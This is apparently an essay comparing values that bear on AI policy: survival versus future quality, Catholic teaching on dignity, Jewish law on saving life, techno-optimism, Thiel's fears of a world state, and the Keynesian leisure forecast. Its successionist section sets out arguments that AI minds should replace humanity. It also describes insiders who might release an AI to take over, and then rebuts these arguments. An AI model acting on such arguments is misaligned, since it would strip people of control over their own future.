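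Most people's intuitions favour the higher score. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi grant that no possible future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. They are not persuaded that value has an upper limit, partly because suffering doesn't seem to have one. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, and if badness were unlimited but goodness were not, a tiny chance of a vast hell could make survival bad in expectation. Answering questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Moorhouse worried about a "missing mood" in the scoring. The joys and discoveries of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far, even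 though the score makes that future sound barren.

The model also assumes that *F* is above zero. If people spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or create digital minds and mistreat them, the future could be worse than no future at all, and raising the chance of survival would then do harm. This possibility is a good reason not to treat survival as valuable regardless of what follows. It is less clearly a reason to work on quality instead, because plans to improve the future can also backfire, and one reader of the essays thought preventing extinction was among the most reliable ways to help.

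Judging plans only by the product of survival and quality would justify some alarming trades. A plan that doubled quality from 10% to 20% but cut the chance of survival from 80% to 50% would raise the product from 0.08 to 0.10. If failing to survive means that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths among people now living would also rise by about 2.4 billion. MacAskill doesn't recommend such trades. He compares only long-run outcomes, and says that obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. A society choosing what to put first would have to count those obligations too, so it can't rank its priorities by the product alone.

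### Whether a poor future can be repaired

Extinction is permanent, but people who inherit a poor future might still improve it. In MacAskill's model, the 10% already includes whatever improvements they are likely to make, so the chance of improvement is not a decisive reason to secure survival and leave quality to later generations. His low figure depends on the claim that those generations will often fail.

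He and his co-authors offer two main reasons for the claim. First, people may never agree on what is good, or may know what is good and prefer something else. An immortal dictator could refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Second, value lock-in might make bad arrangements permanent, for instance if AI systems enforced a constitution forever. MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If they are wrong, and poor futures usually recover, then *F* is already high and survival should come first. Today's efforts to improve the future's quality would also matter less, because later generations would undo or overtake them.

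Their case against maxipok rests on the possibility of permanent but moderate harm. They imagine that terrorists could soon kill everyone with biological weapons, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favors the government, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. On these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

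The same reasoning can change the answer in the invented example. Waiting ten years instead of five lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. Suppose the longer wait also brings a 3% chance that emergency controls on laboratories become a lasting regime that halves the value of the future, and the shorter wait does not. The expected value is then about 0.975 for the ten-year wait and 0.98 for the five-year wait, so a government that cared about quality would wait only five years.

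Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, since there would be few moderate losses to worry about. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than most others, so a civilisation either finds it or wastes nearly everything. They are agnostic about that, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses its share superbly and the rest don't, the total value will fall in the middle. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the January 2026 summary of the paper, replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out. Most futures would then have similar total value, and the priority would be to avoid extinction before the groups spread out. This reply works if the groups' values vary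 independently, but a single early decision about AI might influence nearly all of them.

One reader replied that MacAskill and Assadi attack an unnecessarily strong version of maxipok. A rule of thumb can be useful without always being right, and they don't show that people who tried to follow a different one would do better. The reader also suggested that most lasting mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Such mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok already means trying to prevent them. If this is right, the two sides disagree about fewer cases than they seem to, but people who follow maxipok would have to think hard about values and institutions, not only about extinction risks.

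Survival may also be easier to agree on. One reader wrote that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. Instead of choosing those values now, MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions after careful reflection. Rival governments could accept much of this without agreeing on an ideal future, although a government that wanted its own values to win would have little reason to leave the choice of values open.

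In the April thread, a reader asked Moorhouse why someone with these views would not support pausing AI development immediately, to give people time to think about such questions. Moorhouse tentatively preferred an international pause in two years, because more capable AI could then help answer the questions. Someone who puts survival first would also have to decide whether a later pause, with better tools for safety research, is worth two more years of risk.

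## Human dignity and the acceptance of limits

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), also argues that people should sometimes adopt AI more slowly, but his reason is the worth of each person rather than the odds of extinction. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed an encyclical about industrial workers. Leo XIV ranks the human person above technical progress, profit and power. He mainly criticizes what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything. He warns that a society with this habit can end up "having more" without "being more", and may judge people by what they produce.

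He separates four kinds of dignity. *Moral dignity* depends on how a person acts, *social dignity* on their living conditions and the respect they get, and *existential dignity* on how they see their own worth. *Ontological dignity* belongs to every human being because they exist, and no crime, failure or humiliation can reduce it. If a company replaces its workers with machines and leaves them destitute, the workers lose social dignity but keep all of their ontological dignity, and that is why the company has wronged them.

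Leo calls this deepest dignity infinite, because God's love for each person is infinite and unconditional. Infinite worth is hard to use in a calculation. In the invented case of the AI that cures disease, 50 expected deaths would be as bad as 89, since both totals would be infinite. A Catholic could reply that dignity is a rule about how to treat people, not an amount to add up. On this reading it works much like lexical priority, because no profit, however large, can justify using a person as a mere resource. The rule is a strong reason not to release the system without giving the public a say, but it doesn't settle whether to wait five years or ten.

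### From dignity to policy

Leo uses five further principles to apply dignity to society. Suppose a company's AI system discovers a treatment that gives people twenty more healthy years.

- The *common good* is the set of social conditions that help everyone reach fulfilment. Leo denies that it is the sum of private gains. The treatment could benefit every buyer and still damage the common good, for instance if the old kept all the best jobs.
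- The *universal destination of goods* means that God gave the earth's resources to everybody, so private property has to serve everybody too. Leo extends this to patents, algorithms and data. The company could own its patent, but it couldn't rightly keep the treatment from the poor.
- *Subsidiarity* means that higher authorities should not take over decisions that individuals, families and local bodies can make for themselves. Leo counts large technology companies among the higher authorities, so this one would owe people independent checks, a voice in its decisions and a way to appeal.
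- *Solidarity* means taking responsibility for one another, including strangers and future generations. The company would have to consider the hidden and often exploited workers whose labour keeps AI systems running.
- *Social justice* judges institutions by whether the weakest people can live a dignified life under them. A health service might therefore offer the treatment first where people die youngest.

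Leo wants people to consider these principles together, but he does not rank them or say how to weigh them against each other, so some conflicts remain unresolved. For example, solidarity with the dying is a reason to release a cure quickly, while subsidiarity is a reason to consult people first.

Most of his warnings about AI concern who controls it. Private companies hold the data and computing power, and their systems increasingly decide who gets a job or a loan, without mercy and often without anyone being accountable for the result. He also fears that people who talk to machines that imitate affection may gradually stop wanting human company. Aligning AI with human values would not satisfy him if only a few people chose those values, because their moral outlook would then be built invisibly into everyone's life. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to end the race for military and commercial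 dominance and open the technology to public debate.

In an address at a Catholic university in Chiclayo, Peru, on 13 November 2026 (Vatican, *Apostolic Journey to Peru*, 2026), Leo described submission to the technocratic paradigm as "the most deadly risk". Bostrom and Ord would reserve that description for an event that killed everyone or ruined humanity's future. The two fears support some of the same policies, since a race between laboratories leaves less time for both safety work and public debate. But if a small group of experts could make AI safe by acting in secret, Leo would object to the plan much more strongly than someone who cared only about survival.

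### Transhumanism and human weakness

Leo describes *transhumanism* as the effort to enhance human beings with technology such as biomedicine and algorithms. He describes the more radical forms of *posthumanism* as the belief that humans will merge with machines and the environment, and that humanity will enter a new stage of evolution. He considers these schools of thought distinct, but says they share assumptions about technology and a wish to escape the human condition. He thinks AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain, and that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed".

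His first argument is that if people think of a human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable for the sake of the species. In the twentieth century, for example, governments that wanted to improve their populations sterilised disabled people. But wanting to improve a body doesn't always lead to contempt for people who lack the improvement. Someone who has laser eye surgery need not think less of blind people. The danger is much greater when a government or a company decides which improvements other people need.

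Leo's second argument is that people often flourish through their limits. Illness, old age and failure give others a chance to be compassionate and generous, and can bring wisdom or bring a person closer to God. He even says that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire. This is convincing about grief, because a father who could not be hurt by his daughter's death would hardly love her, but much less so about toothache or dementia, since people could be free of those without loving anyone less.

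Leo shares the transhumanists' hope of going beyond human nature, but disagrees with them about how it can happen and what the result would be. His view follows from the long-held Christian belief that human beings can become "more than human" through God's grace, not through their own power.

### Why longer life is not the highest good

Leo calls life the first of the human rights, because without it people can't exercise any other. Like Hou and Green's argument about survival, this makes life necessary for other goods but doesn't make it the greatest of them. Leo also thinks it is always a mistake to treat one dimension of human existence as absolute. One of his examples of goodness is Maximilian Kolbe, a priest who volunteered to die in place of another prisoner at Auschwitz. If staying alive were the highest good, as in the Don't Die proposal, Kolbe would have chosen badly. For Leo, the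 love of God and neighbour comes first, so a longer life is good, but a person may give it up for someone else.

Pope Leo XIV spoke about death at an audience in Rome on 10 December 2025, which the Holy See Press Office published as *General Audience* (2025). Death seems to him both the most natural and the most unnatural of events, because every living thing dies, yet people want life and eternity for themselves and those they love. Without dismissing that wish, he asked whether science could really defeat death and, if so, whether it could guarantee that "a life without death is also a happy life". Science can't guarantee happiness in a life of eighty years either, so his question isn't an objection to longer lives in particular, but it is a fair reply to anyone who expects the end of ageing to solve every other problem.

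At the same audience he recommended thinking about death, because it teaches people to choose what to make of their lives and let go of what is superfluous. But his main answer was the resurrection. He taught that death is part of life, as the passage to eternal life, and that Christians can await it without fearing that they will disappear forever. Someone who believes this loses far less by dying than someone who thinks death is the end. Still, the belief doesn't imply that people should die at any particular age. In Genesis, Methuselah lives for 969 years, and a Christian who lived that long could still hope for heaven.

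### What a non-believer could accept

An atheist has no reason to see death as a passage or to expect help from grace, and Leo's explanation of why dignity is infinite depends on God. But most of what he asks of governments and companies does not require belief in God. For example, an atheist can also want a human being to answer for an automated decision about a loan. A secular reader could base equal worth on Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves, which is close to Leo's own wording. Leo himself holds that reason can discover universal values by studying human nature, but he fears that powerful people will override inconvenient rights that lack a solid foundation. That may happen, but religious rulers have violated rights too, so faith is not a reliable protection.

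The case for fair access needs no religious premise either. In the Chiclayo address, quoted in *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* (Stevenson, 2026), Leo said that people must not confuse scientific progress with "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while entire peoples suffer poverty and oppression. Even someone who cared only about adding years of life could object to the fees that Bryan Johnson's company Immortals charges its members, because the same money would probably add far more years if spent on basic medicine for poor children. But unequal access is a reason to make a treatment cheaper and share it, not to stop anyone from developing it. Leo's principle about patents supports the same conclusion.

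A non-believer could also accept much of what Leo XIV says about dependence. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte en la universidad de Chiclayo* (2026), he argued that recognising their own fragility opens people to solidarity, while the myth of self-sufficiency makes them selfish. In the encyclical he measures a civilisation by the care it can offer, such as reading to a child or keeping an old person company. Everyone starts life dependent on others, and a society that admired only independence would have little respect for babies or the very ill. Whether fragility makes people kinder is a question of psychology, and the answer surely varies from person to person, since illness leaves some people bitter. Longer and healthier lives would not end dependence, because children would still need parents and friends would still need each other.

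### The charge of excusing preventable deaths

Transhumanists object that praising limits excuses preventable deaths. In the Chiclayo address, as Stevenson quotes it, Leo denied that human limits are a defect and called them "the very condition of human grandeur". The wise men in Bostrom's fable could have said the same about being eaten by the dragon. Compassion for the dying is admirable, but that is no reason to accept preventable deaths, just as firefighters' courage is no reason to keep houses flammable. If a cure for ageing is possible, each year in which people accept old age instead of funding research could lead to tens of millions of deaths.

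Leo's writings contain a reply, which is that people can accept limits and still treat disease. He says it is right to relieve suffering, and that people can embrace technology that does so as long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love. He has also accepted treatment himself. In October 2026 surgeons removed the lower lobe of his right lung because of cancer, according to Human Events, which published Stevenson's article. He objects to seeing illness and old age *primarily* as defects to correct. A doctor can treat a patient's dementia with every available drug and still think the patient is worth as much as anyone else.

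This answers the charge that Leo opposes cures, but it weakens his case against longer lives. By his own test, a treatment that kept a woman of ninety as healthy as she was at forty should be welcome, since she could do more for the people she loves. A drug that ended grief by ending attachment would fail the test. A cure for ageing would still leave people mortal, so someone can accept that they will die and still want science to find one. By Bostrom's figures, people who kept the health of a 20-year-old would live about 1,400 years on average.

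Transhumanists fear that praise of limits will slow research, while Leo fears that people who regard weakness as a defect will neglect those whom medicine cannot cure. Either could happen, but a country can pay for both research on ageing and good care homes. It can therefore respond to Leo's fear by protecting people who are still waiting for a cure, without slowing the research.

### Saving life in Jewish law

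Not every religion ranks life as Leo does. The Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate from late antiquity, teaches that saving a life overrides almost every commandment. Leviticus tells people to live by God's laws, and the rabbis reasoned that they should therefore not die by them. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids most work, people must still dig for survivors, even if they aren't sure that anyone is alive and even if the person they find will live only a short time. The three exceptions are murder, idolatry and certain sexual offences such as incest, which a person must accept death rather than commit.

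This ranking is closer to Don't Die than Leo's is, because it puts life above nearly everything else in the law, regardless of what the person will do with the extra hour. But the three exceptions mean that survival is not the highest value. The Talmud also doesn't assume that everyone would want an endless life. One of its legends describes a city called Luz, which the angel of death may not enter. When its old people grow tired of living, they walk outside the walls and die.

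It is less clear whether the duty to save life extends to research on ageing. In the eighteenth century, Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, received a question from London's Jewish community about whether doctors could dissect a dead patient to learn how to treat others. He would allow it only if a patient who might benefit was already there, because almost any activity might eventually save somebody's life. By that standard, the distant hope of a cure for ageing would not override other duties. People now dying of a disease that AI could soon cure would have a much stronger claim.

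## Progress, liberty or successor minds above human safety

Landau would not let the distant hope of a cure override other duties, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives that hope enormous weight in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Andreessen is one of several people who refuse to put human safety first. He puts technological progress first. The investor Peter Thiel fears that a politics of safety will end in tyranny, and *successionists* think AI minds could rightly replace humanity. All of them object to much of what AI safety researchers propose, but for different reasons, and they disagree about whether humans should still exist in the long run.

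### Technology as the source of everything good

Andreessen believes everything good comes from economic growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that because populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources have limits, only technology can keep growth going forever. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everyone else, so Andreessen regards innovation as a kind of philanthropy.

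In this argument, Andreessen values technology as a means to longer, richer lives and a population of 50 billion or more. A machine that killed everyone would therefore be a failure by his own standard, so how fast to develop technology should depend partly on how likely that is. The manifesto contains no estimate of that likelihood, and it lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" that has supposedly gone on for six decades.

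He is confident because people have invented vaccines against epidemics and new crops against famine, and he thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones that technology creates. His best example of the harm in caution is nuclear power. He blames the West's failure to build more reactors on the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. That failure probably did lead to many deaths, because countries burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. But people would be alive to build a safer reactor after even the worst reactor accident, and nobody would be left to try again if an AI killed everyone.

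The Nordhaus estimate also implies that inventors, who receive only a small part of the benefit of their inventions, usually bear only a small part of the harm. If a company's AI killed everyone, its owners and staff would be a tiny fraction of the dead, so the company has less reason to be careful than the rest of the world would like.

If deaths during a delay count as murder, then deaths from a reckless launch must as well, so calling them murder doesn't remove the need to compare the risks of delaying and launching.

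Andreessen doesn't seem to have changed his mind. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defend the manifesto as an answer to pessimism about technology. Investors who share his outlook have also won over the Trump administration, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

### From fear of catastrophe to a world state

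Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, which sells surveillance tools to governments. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who imitates Christ and rules the world before it ends. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes leaked recordings of the lectures. In March 2026 he took the lectures to Rome. Bove's *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (2026) reports that politicians there called his ideas scandalous.

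He had already explained the core of the argument in October 2024, in an interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford:

1. Since 1945 people have had weapons that could end the world, and they now fear AI and engineered pandemics as well.
2. No country can remove these dangers alone, so frightened people demand an effective world government. Thiel's example is Bostrom, who has argued for stronger global governance.
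3. To stop everyone everywhere from building dangerous AI, such a government would have to monitor "every keystroke".
4. Nobody could check its power or move away from it, so people would lose their liberty.

Thiel thinks this solves a puzzle in two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming Antichrist takes over the world, but neither author explains how he persuades people to submit. Thiel's answer is that the Antichrist talks constantly about Armageddon and promises "peace and safety". In the lectures, Reason reports, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Bostrom, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

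He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but that stopping technology would be more dangerous than developing it. He argues that without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics becomes nastier and more autocratic. He also doubts that a world state would keep anyone safe, because its AI might still go wrong. He therefore thinks that giving up liberty could endanger survival too.

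### What the argument needs

Fear of nuclear war has lasted for eighty years without producing a world government. Countries signed arms treaties and let foreign inspectors into their reactors, but they remained independent. Thiel could point to the tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions he complained about in the lectures, which have made it hard to hide money almost anywhere. These show that governments can build a tight system of control together. But they built it mainly to collect taxes and fight crime and terrorism, so it is weak evidence that fear of the apocalypse leads to a world state.

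The third step depends on how easily people can build dangerous AI. If it takes an enormous data centre, governments can inspect data centres without monitoring everyone else's keystrokes. Thiel's worry is much more serious if a laptop is enough.

The argument also needs an estimate of how likely a limited agreement is to grow into a tyranny, because Thiel's fear of that outcome doesn't by itself show whether a treaty is worth signing. Suppose an AI treaty has a 2% chance of leading to a permanent world dictatorship, and that this would be as bad as extinction. The treaty would be worth signing if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about two percentage points. If the chance of dictatorship were 30%, hardly any treaty would be worth signing.

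Instead, he argues that people should worry more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. But people ignore many dangers because those dangers are unlikely, and not everybody ignores tyranny. Leo XIV fears that a few companies will control AI, and Bostrom, one of the supposed legionnaires, counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

Thiel also relies on the Bible for the idea that the world state comes before Armageddon, and for the slogan "peace and safety". In Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, the source of the slogan, destruction comes suddenly while people are saying those words. The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist, and the people in it feel secure, whereas those in Thiel's account are terrified. The religion magazine Arc points out that biblical and medieval writers made the Antichrist part of Armageddon, not someone who gains power by warning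 of it.

Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe develop the theology in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay in First Things. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times, and that he saw signs of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. They base this on hints in Benedict's books and letters. The essay mentions AI only as one of several dangers that young people fear, so its account of Benedict, even if correct, doesn't help us judge whether an AI treaty would lead to tyranny.

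Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. This is a reason to check Thiel's claims carefully, but they could be true even if he profits from them. Lichtenberg also complains that the theory closes the debate, because if regulators are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is well designed.

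Thiel's own advice about trade suggests a way around this. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should send people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because they will fight over the details. A government could likewise send people who fear a world state to negotiate an AI treaty. They might insist on an expiry date and strict limits on what inspectors can see.

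### A worthy successor

Andreessen and Thiel both want humans to have a future, but Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more interested in what comes after humans. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. He calls such an intelligence a *worthy successor*. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York. According to Vox, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

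Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. According to Vox, he told the symposium that nothing else in the universe may be as rare or valuable as consciousness. In his view, the flame is what matters, and AI might carry it much further, with kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine. If so, he asks, shouldn't people let it?

Though attractive, the torch comparison doesn't support replacing humanity, because a torch can light another and keep burning. If AI minds would have wonderful lives, that is a reason to create some, and the universe has plenty of room for both them and humans. To justify letting humanity disappear, Faggella would also have to show that humans would hinder those minds.

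His argument also gives people a strong reason to be careful, because nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. If humanity handed the universe to brilliant machines that felt nothing, the flame would go out, which by Faggella's standard would be about the worst possible outcome. A successionist who took the argument seriously would want much more research on consciousness before anyone gave up control. Faggella doesn't welcome every successor. In a January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter, he discussed scenarios to avoid.

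Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, replies that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". This explains why people may care about their own survival without proving that they are the best carriers of consciousness. But a conscious AI would be valuable to itself in the same way, so the reply doesn't settle what to do if people's interests and the AI's conflict.

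Other successionists appeal to evolution. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, thinks people should help the universe become more intelligent, whatever form the intelligence takes. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls succession to AI inevitable and says that people should not resist it. But succession could be inevitable without being good, just as a virus can be both very fit and deadly. And if people could prevent succession, they would need some other reason to let it happen.

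### Musk's bootloader

A *bootloader* is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and then has nothing left to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 Elon Musk hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By April 2025 he thought it increasingly likely that they were just that. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

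Many people took this as an endorsement of human replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions, including that of Gary Marcus, who found it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, in which Musk has recast his old warning but still worries about safety. The post supports either reading, because Musk did not say whether humans would go to the stars with the superintelligence they send or die out.

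His later remarks support the milder reading. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine published on 1 December, he said that humanity may be a bootloader but that he is still on "team human", according to *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. He also recalled falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AI would do to people.

According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk argued that civilisation needs humans as a backup because digital superintelligence has yet to prove itself reliable, while humans have already shown that they can survive on Earth. This practical argument is good for now, but it would get weaker every year that the machines kept working. The belief that humans matter for their own sake doesn't depend on the machines being unreliable.

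### Impartial concern for all minds

The most careful argument for succession comes from total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being across all beings that can feel. On this view, a unit of happiness counts the same in a human, a shrimp or a computer. Suppose the energy that supports one happy person could run 1,000 digital minds, each ten times as happy. Giving the energy to the digital minds would then produce 10,000 times as much well-being, so if there isn't enough for both, total utilitarianism implies that the digital minds should get it.

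Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues against this reasoning in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Philosophers have long imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much pleasure from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Sentient AI could become such a creature, and Hendrycks thinks a theory that would sacrifice humanity for it must be wrong.

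He also rejects the premise of impartiality. The philosopher Peter Singer admires a doctor, Paul Farmer, who thought it a "failure of empathy" to love his own daughter more than other children. To Hendrycks, and surely to most parents, this seems inhuman. He prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. Under this theory, humans could be kind to AIs without letting AIs replace them.

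In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. With the numbers above, the humans' share would reduce total well-being by only about 0.01%, so a utilitarian with even slight doubts about the theory should agree to it. Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If the choice were instead between guaranteed human survival and a vast number of happy AIs with some risk of human extinction, he expects utilitarians to take the risk.

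They might reply that nobody knows whether AIs can be happy at all. That reply is weak on its own, because a 1% chance that the digital minds are conscious still leaves their expected well-being 100 times as high as the person's. A better reply is that extinction is permanent, while a century's delay would lose very little if the future lasts for billions of years. A utilitarian should therefore keep humans safe until researchers find out what machines feel, but this argument doesn't protect humans after that.

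A more lasting reply is that someone can believe every mind matters equally and also that each has a right not to be killed or pushed aside for the benefit of others. A judge who treats all citizens equally doesn't let a large family seize a widow's house, even if the family would gain more than she would lose. On this view, AIs could have the same moral standing as humans and still have no right to replace them. Total utilitarians can't accept such a right as a basic principle, but people can care impartially about all minds without being total utilitarians.

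Eigenism may not protect humans as well as Hendrycks hopes. An office worker in California might feel much closer to an AI companion than to a girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If connection determines how much others matter, the companion could come first. To avoid this, Eigenists would have to guarantee every person a minimum of concern, however distant, but that would bring back some of the impartiality they wanted to reject.

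Hendrycks claims that utilitarians inside AI companies are an "insider threat" and that the government may eventually need to block their influence. He cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence concerns shared houses and marriages within the effective altruism movement, and he grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His quotation from the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", supports his claim more directly. Even so, a company can forbid its staff to release a system without permission, and can enforce that rule without asking about their moral views.

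### Liberty without replacement

Suppose a superintelligent system offers to govern the world. It would end war and disease, and over several centuries digital minds would replace humans. Andreessen should refuse, since he insists that people are the masters of technology and that "all the machines work for us". Thiel should refuse because this would be a world state that nobody could leave. Faggella might well accept if the digital minds were conscious.

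Andreessen lists Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The two can work together while faster progress helps both their causes. But Verdon regards permanent loyalty to the human form as too restrictive, while Andreessen wants billions more humans, so they would want opposite things if machines ever stopped serving people.

Successionists also have less reason to hurry than Andreessen does. A worldwide pause could give them a few decades for research that might prevent them from handing the universe to machines that feel nothing. Thiel would see the same pause as a step towards tyranny. Anyone who puts liberty first should side with the public in a case that Hendrycks describes, where voters choose to keep humans in control and some utilitarians consider releasing an AI to take over anyway.

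A defender of liberty has good reason to oppose human replacement. Torres thinks almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI to take over, but cites no survey. Even if a large minority did want it, they would have no right to choose it for everyone else. A defender of liberty could still let a woman merge her own mind with a machine, as long as she didn't force her neighbours to do the same.

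## Whether wealth and status would matter less in an age of plenty

Andreessen hopes that technology will make everyone far richer. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes asked what people would value after that had happened. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and that people would then stop admiring the pursuit of wealth. He thought that loving money for its own sake had always been a "somewhat disgusting morbidity", but that society had to keep praising greed and thrift for at least another century because they were building up the capital that would end poverty. So he was predicting an adaptation, not a revision of people's ultimate values.

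Keynes divided needs into *absolute* ones, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and *relative* ones, which people feel only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to other things. He predicted that they would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most people would be discontented without any work.

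Keynes wanted society to value "the art of life itself" instead of wealth, and to honour people who know how to enjoy the present. He mocked the "purposive" man, who loves only his cat's kittens' kittens, not the cat itself, and hopes to win a "spurious and delusive immortality" for his actions. Bryan Johnson, who wonders what people in the 25th century will think of him, fits this description fairly well. Keynes also feared the age he predicted. He thought people who had learned only to strive might suffer a kind of nervous breakdown when they no longer needed to, and that most of the idle rich of his own day had used their freedom badly.

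### Games, experience and virtue

The philosopher John Danaher takes up the same fear in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and that society should hurry to automate them. He sees a harder problem when machines also take over science, medicine and the fight against poverty, because people then lose the chance to achieve anything that matters to the world. They could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the important problems to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits they choose. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole.

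Danaher argues that such a life isn't trivial, because players develop real skills, friendships and virtues even if nothing outside the game depends on the result. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But chess players care a great deal about their ratings, and only one of them can be world champion. Danaher's utopia would make wealth less important while giving people many new ways to compete for status.

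Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", where machines do everything better than people can. He points out that this would undermine many hobbies as well as jobs. Someone who jogs to stay fit has no reason to jog if a pill works just as well, and even parents might wonder whether a robot would do better with their children. Bostrom suggests five values that could survive this: pleasure, the richness of experience, activities done for their own sake, purposes people set themselves, and purposes that come from their relationships and traditions. For example, a man who has promised to scatter his mother's ashes can't keep the promise by sending a robot.

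Virtuism, a recent proposal on an internet forum, would make helping others the main source of status. AI would measure how much happiness each person brings others, and hoarding money would earn no prestige. A reformed criminal who kept improving could outrank someone who had never offended but had done little good. Its author worries that people will fake good deeds to raise their scores, and that a government could use the system to police virtue. Even if it worked perfectly, people would still compete for rank, though this would do more good than competing over money.

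### Working hours since 1930

The hundred years covered by Keynes's forecast are nearly over. Incomes per person in Britain and the United States are already between four and eight times what they were in 1930, so he was right about growth. He was much less accurate about leisure. People work fewer hours than they did then and spend longer in retirement, but most full-time employees still work more than 35 hours a week. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Kaushik Basu calls the forecast "far off the mark", though he admires the hope for a fairer society behind it.

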